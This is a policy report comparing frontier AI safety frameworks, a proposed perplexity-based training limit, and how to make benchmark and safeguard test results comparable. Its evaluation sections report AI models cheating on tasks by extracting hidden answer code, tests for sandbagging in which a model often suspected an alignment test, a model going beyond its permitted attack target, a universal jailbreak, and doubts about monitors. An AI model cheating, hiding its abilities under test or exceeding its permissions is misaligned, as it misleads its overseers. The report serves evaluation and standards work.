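| Trigger for safeguards | Reaching either threshold | Main threshold: before release, with security controls during development. Higher threshold: during development, whatever the release plans | Reaching the level at which an unprotected model may pose heightened risk |
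| Required response | The safeguards assigned to that threshold | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Protection of the weights and limits on deployment |

These differences could affect whether a real model crosses a threshold. For example, a model might greatly speed up a state laboratory's work on a known agent, but give novices little help and still need people to run the equipment. It could cross Anthropic's higher threshold, which includes accelerating existing processes. It might cross neither of OpenAI's, because the main one concerns novices and the higher one requires a new threat or full automation. Under Google DeepMind's wording, someone would have to estimate how much harm the laboratory was likely to do with the extra speed.

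The point of comparison may matter even more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that novices complete a laboratory exercise 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 8% with those of 2023, 20% with the best models already on the market and 22% with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 14 over the 2023 tools, but only 2 over its current rivals. If the rule allowed an increase of at most 10 points, the model would fail when compared with either year's tools but pass when compared with its current rivals.

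Some developers do use the current market as their baseline. Microsoft compares a model with tools available now, including models whose weights anyone can download. Meta looks for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, don't already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep". In the example, five successive models could each add 2 points without any crossing the threshold, although together they would add 10.

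A fixed year prevents that, but the Forum doubts that developers can keep to it without industry-wide standards, since a rival with looser rules could pull ahead. Several frameworks let the developer relax its safeguards in that case. A common standard would remove much of this objection among the developers it covered, which is a good reason for it to use a fixed year. Developers outside the standard could still pull ahead, and the standard would need to account for risks that had changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

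### What the frameworks share

The frameworks are much more alike in structure than in wording. METR identified nine elements and counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each one in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
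| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Set times or frequency for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six frameworks had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Frameworks without the least common element have a serious gap, because a threshold offers little protection if testers underestimate the model's capabilities. A standard could fill this gap fairly easily by requiring testers to try as hard as a capable attacker would to draw those capabilities out.

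Developers also largely agree on which dangers to prioritise. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons in some form, and nearly as many cover cyberattacks. The Forum adds a third area of emerging agreement, advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes models that pursue their own goals or rapidly improve themselves. Every Forum member covers at least two of the three. The lists otherwise differ. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation, Meta's covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, and Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination.

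Developers can use similar terms to mean different things. OpenAI uses "novice" for someone with a basic relevant technical background, but Microsoft's example of a *medium*-skilled actor is someone with a science or engineering education. Both companies have a "Critical" level, but Microsoft's includes significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person making a known weapon, while OpenAI uses the term only for new threats and full automation. Before comparing developers' results, a standards body would need to define the people in the scenario, perhaps by listing their coursework and laboratory experience.

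The European Union's Code of Practice, in the passage METR quotes, requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. This gives their thresholds a common form, but one developer can still set a tier much higher than another.

### Capability limits, outcome limits and required processes

A safety requirement can address a model's capabilities, how much harm the model is likely to cause, or the steps its developer must take before release. Each type of requirement suits a different kind of evidence.

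Capability limits, such as the thresholds in most frameworks, are useful because a developer can test whether a model can do the dangerous task before release, without guessing how many people would want to misuse it. But a model's abilities are only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Knowledge that helps a drug researcher may also help someone make a weapon, and the same ability is less dangerous behind good safeguards than in a model whose weights anyone can download and alter. A capability limit also covers only the abilities its drafters thought to list.

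An outcome limit is closer to what people care about, which is how much harm occurs. It also lets a developer choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk, whether that is a better filter or a smaller group of customers. But nobody can estimate the risk well. Suppose a standard allowed a model to add no more than one expected death a year through biological attacks. One expert might think the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in a million, which adds 0.1 expected deaths, so the model passes. Another might think the chance rises by one in a thousand, which adds 100 expected deaths, so the model fails. Nuclear engineers can often base such estimates on past component failures, but the Forum notes that AI developers mostly have to rely on expert judgment.

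A rule can require a process, such as running certain tests, publishing the results and having someone independent review them. Any developer can follow such a rule now, and an outsider can check whether it did. The steps can also stay in place while the science changes, which is useful when thresholds from 2023 already need rewriting. California's Senate Bill 53 mainly works this way. But a developer can complete every step and still release a dangerous model, because the process sets no limit on risk.

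Most frameworks combine the first two forms. In the Forum's description, crossing a capability threshold leads to closer assessment, and a second threshold then determines whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. The frameworks are vaguest about this second threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently" minimise the risk, Microsoft to "effectively" reduce potential harms and Amazon to "appropriately" mitigate the risks. Amazon does give an example of appropriate mitigation, in which malicious actors can't reliably get the dangerous help.

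A standard could offer a workable compromise by requiring safeguards once a model reaches a specified capability and judging them with a fixed test, such as a month of attempts by skilled outsiders to get past them. This would still measure risk only indirectly, but two developers who applied it could tell whether they had reached the same result. They couldn't do that if the standard only required safeguards to be "sufficiently" strong.

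### A common limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by how well the models predict text, and should agree on capability limits based partly on that measure. Such limits wouldn't depend on listing dangerous tasks.

The measure applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token. A token is a word or part of one. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. To test a base model, they give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the tester gives the model the first three words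 and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. Perfect prediction would score 0. Perplexity is *e* raised to this average, about 2.2 in the example, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

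A model that predicts text better can also compress it further. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly (2024)* applies Claude Shannon's source coding theorem to language models. Under this theorem, an ideal code uses fewer bits for likelier text. For example, a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one quarter takes two. Pachocki believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress, and that later training mainly puts that intelligence to use.

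OpenAI published scores going back to GPT-3.5. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text was a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with the main values. The typical probability in the table is a geometric average calculated from each score.

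| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

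OpenAI saw major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8, even though the differences look small. Kanchwala also reports that Pachocki admitted nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Developers might therefore learn from the measure that unexpected abilities are likely, but not which ones to test for.

The 0.68 to 0.70 window is a forecast of where new abilities may appear, not a proposed limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit or date. He proposed that developers agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit and milestone.

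His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current checks to become less reliable as models improve and get better at recognising tests. He also thinks AI could help produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research is likely to fall behind. This is the argument for agreeing on a limit before anyone knows exactly which danger it will prevent.

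The milestone needs to be drafted as carefully as the limit. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean a tool that catches half of a model's hidden misbehaviour or 99% of it. Someone would have to choose the required detection rate, an acceptable rate of false alarms and the models to test the tool on. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume. If he is right, developers would have to choose between an indefinite pause and a milestone that provides too little evidence of safety.

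Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea of common limits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) cites early coverage of the proposal, but neither that coverage nor Pachocki's post mentions another developer agreeing to such limits. Microsoft soon supported publishing scores and released a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test text. This helps establish a common measure but doesn't commit Microsoft to a limit.

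### What perplexity misses

Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledges in a post. Scores are hard to compare between developers, the metric doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

The third weakness is probably the most damaging to a limit. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in between by training models to reason, which doesn't lower perplexity. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, scored noticeably better than either. A limit a little below GPT-4's score could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5.2. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements"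 would allow a limit to account for reasoning training, but the limit would then depend largely on those other measurements.

Deciding how far apart to set successive limits is hard because the lowest possible score is unknown. It is above 0, since some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. If the minimum were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same move would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so equal steps in the score could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

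Andrew O'Shei argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026) that perplexity has too little to do with danger, because compression does not show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems. He would rather test whether models complete tasks and stay within their permissions in isolated environments. Such tests fit the form of a safety requirement much better, because each can be tied to a specific harm and a path to it. But like every capability limit, they depend on someone thinking of the dangerous ability first. Perplexity seems more useful as a signal to begin wider testing than as a substitute for it.

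A limit would also give developers a reason to score badly, whereas benchmarks usually tempt them to score well. Stein-Perlman thought developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could sabotage its score on a known text, but thought the measure was harder to game than most alternatives. A developer could cheat by leaving out training data that resembled the test text and adding it after the measurement, so a standard would have to require another test after any further pretraining.

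Stein-Perlman preferred to cap the computing power that developers use. He argued that if the limit applied to models instead, developers would keep discovering better training methods, which could be used as soon as the limit ended or someone stole them. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred a limit based on perplexity to one based on computing power alone, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. A perplexity limit should register a better base model however the developer produced it, including through a clever method that needs little hardware, which a compute cap can miss.

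### Comparing models that divide text differently

Developers are hard to compare partly because they use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Tokenisers also change between generations of models. GPT-3 had about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model that divides the same text into more tokens has less to predict in each one, so its average score per token can look better even if it predicts the whole text less well.

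In an invented example, two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text, a byte being the unit computers use to store characters. Their scores are in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. Dividing nats by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts them to bits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Log-perplexity (nats per token) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total nats | 200 | 208 |
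| Total bits | 289 | 300 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.300 |

Model B scores better per token, but it is the worse predictor because it needs about 4% more bits to encode the whole text. Under a limit of 0.70 nats per token, B's developer would have to stop and A's could continue, although A is the stronger base model. If the developers used A's tokeniser to convert that limit to 0.252 bits per byte, B would reach it at about 0.55 nats per token, and neither model would have reached it yet.

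Davidmanheim wrote that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They are right that the adjustment is easy, but Davidmanheim's complaint was that rivals shouldn't have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair to them.

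OpenAI's own series may have a similar problem because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the published scores may not correct for the change. Microsoft's MAI-2 avoids this problem because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and test text. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other comparisons might need bits per byte and different test texts.

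Scoring every developer's models by the byte on the same text would remove the distortion from tokenisers, but the text would still not be neutral. OpenAI's models, for example, have probably learned from other code written in the company's style, which would give them an advantage over equally capable rivals on its internal code. Under a limit, that advantage would count against OpenAI, because its rivals would appear to be further from the limit. A mixture of new code, prose and scientific writing in several languages would be fairer, although someone would have to decide how much each part counted.

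The text would also have to stay secret, or a developer that wanted to avoid the limit could prepare to do badly on it. But developers can't measure their base models on a text they don't have, so they would have to trust someone else to run the test on models they normally keep private. Otherwise, the standard would need a fresh text each time and a way to show that it was as hard as the last one.

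## Measuring effectiveness so that results compare

Capability thresholds and perplexity limits work only if someone can measure a model accurately enough to tell whether it exceeds them. Buyers who read a developer's launch post also assume that the model has been measured accurately. Effectiveness, as a quality dimension, means that the model and its safeguards both work as the developer claims. For example, a company might say that its model fixes 80% of a set of software bugs and that its misuse filter stops every request for help with a cyberattack. A common standard would let a buyer or regulator compare those figures with a rival's.

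At the moment, results from different evaluations mostly can't be compared. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, looked at four programs that people use to run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. All four used different wording for the instructions, and their default settings for randomness varied too. This made little difference on such a simple test, but Epoch AI found much larger effects for agents, which use tools and work through many steps.

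### What has to match

For two developers' results to compare, a standard has to fix at least six things.

| What to fix | What the standard would state |
|---|---|
| Task set | Which tasks, in which version, with none left out |
| Harness | The tools, the prompts and what the model can remember between steps |
| Budget | Reasoning effort, tokens, time and money allowed per task |
| Attempts | How many tries, and whether the score is the average, the best or the worst of them |
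| Scoring | Who or what grades the answers, and how refusals and technical errors count |
| Cheating | What counts as cheating and what it does to the score |

Developers can depart from a task set without bad intent. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding test because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anything from 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23.

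A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. If a model solves a task on 30% of tries, and each try is independent, it scores 30% on average, 83% if one success in five tries is enough (1 − 0.7⁵), and about 0.2% if all five must succeed (0.3⁵). The 83% figure suits a question about attackers, who can keep trying, while a hospital would care more about how often all five tries succeed.

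Results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget, so such results are only a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs $50 and works 2% of the time, a success costs about $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

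### One model, two scores

The clearest case of a harness effect involves GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two scores on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, got the lower score with its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, let Astra keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. It also used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model doesn't lose the early parts. These changes affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard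 harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with the same two features turned on. Without them, the model had to work out the game afresh at every move and could no longer see its oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI argued that people comparing models should use the settings OpenAI uses in its own products.

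ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every developer, and it now reports both scores with labels. Reporting both seems right, because a shared harness helps in ranking models by removing one advantage unrelated to the model. But a safety threshold should apply to the higher score, since a customer or an attacker can use the better harness too.

Labelling a score with its harness only helps if readers keep the label when they compare scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

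ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Epoch AI found that changing the harness still moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company hosting a model can also distort a result. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so an open model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

### Faulty tasks

A shared harness doesn't help if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified takes 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In one case, the hidden tests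 called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

The roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set, so a model with no inside knowledge might score no higher than about 84%, even if it solved everything else. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to measure genuine improvement.

The models had, however, seen some of the test's questions or answers in training, which is called contamination. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe models from three developers for memories of the test, all of them reproduced details of some problems or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced the original fix with its exact line numbers. Contamination raises a score while faulty tests lower it, and nobody can tell from the score alone how large each effect was.

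OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A closer review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some reject correct work, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

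By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks really are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks.

Outside evaluators had already adopted the test. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model in the same setup to make the comparison fair, but a shared setup can't fix a faulty task. OpenAI was also auditing a test on which it competes, so independent doubts about the test are helpful. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

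### Cheating and test awareness

When evaluators catch a model cheating, for example by copying a solution, they have to decide how to score the attempt. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different estimates from the same runs depending on how it scored cheating.

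| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies far beyond METR's reliable range |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

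If a standard required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, the same model would fall below the threshold under METR's usual method and above it under either alternative. Counting cheating as failure seems the best default for claims about useful work, since the model didn't do the work. But it may understate capability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. A standard could specify one way of treating cheating for the headline figure and require developers to publish the results of the others beside it. Developers should also report cheating attempts separately, since the ability to find and exploit flaws in a test is useful for attacking other software.

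A model might also behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling it, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. OpenAI reports in its playbook that the model still answered almost everything correctly. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% in versions of the test without that pressure.

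The good scores are evidence against sandbagging in that test, but weaker evidence of good behaviour in general, because a model may behave well when it suspects it is being tested. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may just have learned to avoid detection.

Test awareness is harder to standardise than a budget or a harness. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to report any test awareness that a model expresses. It adds that a model may be aware without saying so, and that measuring unspoken awareness is still a research problem.

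### How much a score can prove

Even a sound test with an honest model gives an uncertain result, because it uses a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 6 points either way. The model's score on a much larger set of similar questions could plausibly be from 71% to 83%. Epoch AI ran an open model on the test with different prompts and randomness settings and got averages from 74% to 80%, but found that the differences were not statistically significant.

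Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 6,800. Running the same 198 questions again helps less than it seems to, because it averages out random variation in the model's answers to each question but doesn't measure how the model would do on different questions.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, recommend statistical models that separate these sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is. These models could help a standards body decide whether to pay for more questions or more attempts.

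Safeguard tests raise a different problem because the goal is zero failures. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true failure rate of 1%, 300 trials have about a 4.9% chance of producing no failures. Seeing no failures in 300 trials is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

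When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number needed rises to about 4,700. A filter that fails once in 1,000 harmful requests would still let through about 100 of every 100,000.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but how much the 0% shows about the true rate depends on the number of trials. With zero failures in 50 trials, a true rate of nearly 6% would still be plausible. With zero in 3,000, the highest plausible rate would be 0.1%. A standard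 should therefore require developers to report the number of trials alongside the percentage.

The trials also have to be independent. Running ten prompts 30 times each produces 300 trials, but if all ten prompts miss a safeguard's weak spot, the 290 repeat runs add very little information.

### Attackers don't sample at random

These bounds assume that each request in real use is drawn from the same pool as the test requests. An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for a request that works, using it again and telling other people about it.

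If one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a filter, a tester who tries 300 random phrasings will see no failures about 97% of the time and might report a failure rate below 1%. That estimate is correct for random requests, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who has found the phrasing, because he will get past the filter every time.

According to OpenAI's playbook, experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that bypassed the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that applied the method automatically across a long conversation. Testing more random prompts would have been a poor substitute for their skill.

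OpenAI wants safeguard tests to match the abilities of the expected attacker. Testing a claim about expert misuse requires expert testers, a stated budget and whatever harness such an attacker could build. The result describes how much effort the safeguards withstood, such as a month of attempts by skilled testers, and can't be converted into a failure rate.

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that writes benchmarks, has tried to standardise part of this measurement. It measures how often a model avoids unsafe answers in ordinary use and under attack, then subtracts the second rate from the first to get a "resilience gap". None of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as in ordinary use. According to the MLCommons white paper, the method relies on attacks that are already public. This makes results easy to compare, but a developer can fairly easily improve its results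 by blocking the known attacks, so a small gap is weak evidence that a model would resist new ones.

### Agreeing on a method

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is partly a proposal for what future standards should require. It recommends that evaluators first state which of three kinds of claim they are testing. To test the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack.

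The report should then describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget and the methods used to draw out the system's abilities. It should also explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how any cases they found changed the score. If the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons had included this information, readers would have found it hard to confuse the 99.9% and 7.8% figures.

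The playbook has limits as a common standard. It is one developer's advice, and it leaves open how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its own models at least once in Codex, its coding agent, and offers the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness. Rivals might fairly object that they trained their models to work with other tools. A neutral body could avoid the argument by requiring two results for each model, one from a shared harness and one from a harness the developer chooses.

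Officials from the International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, reached a preliminary consensus on a narrower method at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026). In the guide it published in July 2026, the network advises always scoring every model the same way, but says the prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

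The guide also tells evaluators to use separate questions for adjusting the setup and for the final score, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions being scored. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning. On a test the size of GPQA-Diamond, this would leave roughly 40 to 60 questions for the final score, and the margin of error on a 77% score would grow to between 11 and 13 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Still, small tests may have too few questions for both careful tuning and a precise result.

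The guide doesn't cover the tests that most of the severe-risk thresholds depend on: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of a model's inclinations, and trials of how much a model helps people.

### The formal standards

NIST's work is further along for simple tests than for difficult ones. In January 2026 it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments due by the end of March. The draft is voluntary guidance for evaluators on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The International Network's guide draws heavily on it and still linked to the first public draft in July.

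A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own goals. This method suits a bank checking a customer-service system better than a regulator comparing developers. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has also started testing models on unseen data, initially with models that interpret images.

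ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) came out in November of that year and adapts an existing series on software testing. *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), another part of the series, reached a final draft in 2026.

The parts most relevant to frontier models are behind the others. Work on the red teaming part, which covers tests where people play the attacker, began in April 2025, according to *Red teaming*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. That part was still unpublished in May 2026. SmartCitiesWorld reported that Singapore proposed a further part to standardise benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. In June 2026 that document, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, was an approved project with a working draft.

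MLCommons has test results from its AILuminate benchmark, which gives models an overall safety grade and a grade for each type of hazard. In June 2026 MLCommons offered the benchmark in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. Its jailbreak benchmark was still a version 0.5 draft, although MLCommons had hoped to reach version 1.0 in the first quarter of the year. The consortium is also working on a reliability standard for agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

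### Tests that wear out

A good argument against standardising tests at all is that they can go out of date quickly. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after publishing it, and on its recommended replacement within five months. If a standards body takes two years to agree on a set of questions, every leading model might already be able to pass the test when it is published.

Keeping test questions private makes it harder to train on them, but also harder to find faults in them. OpenAI could find the faulty SWE-bench tasks because it could read them. Independent reviewers could help by inspecting a private set under confidentiality agreements. It is also hard to keep the questions from a developer whose model runs on its own servers, because they have to be sent there.

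Rotating the questions limits the damage from leaks but makes scores from different years hard to compare. A model that scores 70% on last year's questions and 60% on this year's might have memorised some of the old ones, or the new ones might be harder. Evaluators can partly distinguish these explanations by running older models on both sets. Similarly, METR re-evaluated earlier models when it expanded its task suite and changed its testing software, so that it could compare them with newer models.

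The best reply is to standardise the method and let the questions change. Rules about budgets, attempts, cheating and margins of error would still have been valid after both SWE-bench audits, and would apply equally to the next coding test. These rules alone aren't enough to set a pass mark, because 80% on one set of tasks may be easier to reach than 60% on another. Someone would have to recalibrate the mark each time the questions changed, probably by testing a few reference models and skilled people on the new set. That takes a lot of work, but is easier than persuading every developer to accept a new standard twice a year.

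Longer tasks may strain even this arrangement. According to The Information, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said at a conference in July 2026 that models are close to being able to work for weeks or indefinitely. Testing a model could then take longer than training it.

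## Setting time limits for testing, disclosure and incident reports

If testing a model takes weeks, a developer with impatient rivals will be tempted to stop early. A common standard can reduce that temptation by setting the same minimum testing time for everyone. Time limits are among the easiest requirements to write because they mean the same thing for every developer and measuring them requires no harness or grader. An outsider who knows the start and end dates can check compliance.

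The main difficulty with time limits is knowing when they start. Most run from an event, such as the discovery that a model has broken into someone's computer, and often only the developer knows when that happened. A developer can therefore gain time by not looking for problems, or by delaying a conclusion about the ones it finds. The length of a limit is also hard to justify. California and New York define an incident in almost the same words, but California allows 15 days to report one and New York allows 72 hours.

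### Four clocks

Tests, safety documents, incident reports and repairs each need their own time limit, because a developer can be prompt with one and slow with another.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Who can verify the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testers get working access to the version the developer plans to use | Release or wide internal use begins | Testers know the start. Anyone can see a public release, but only the developer knows when internal use began |
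| Publication | The developer releases a model | The safety document goes online | Anyone |
| Incident report | The developer learns of the incident | The right authority receives the report | The authority knows when the report arrived. The developer's own records show when it learned of the incident |
| Repair | Someone confirms the fault | The fix passes a fresh test | Whoever owns the faulty system, plus an outsider who repeats the test |

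### How long testers get

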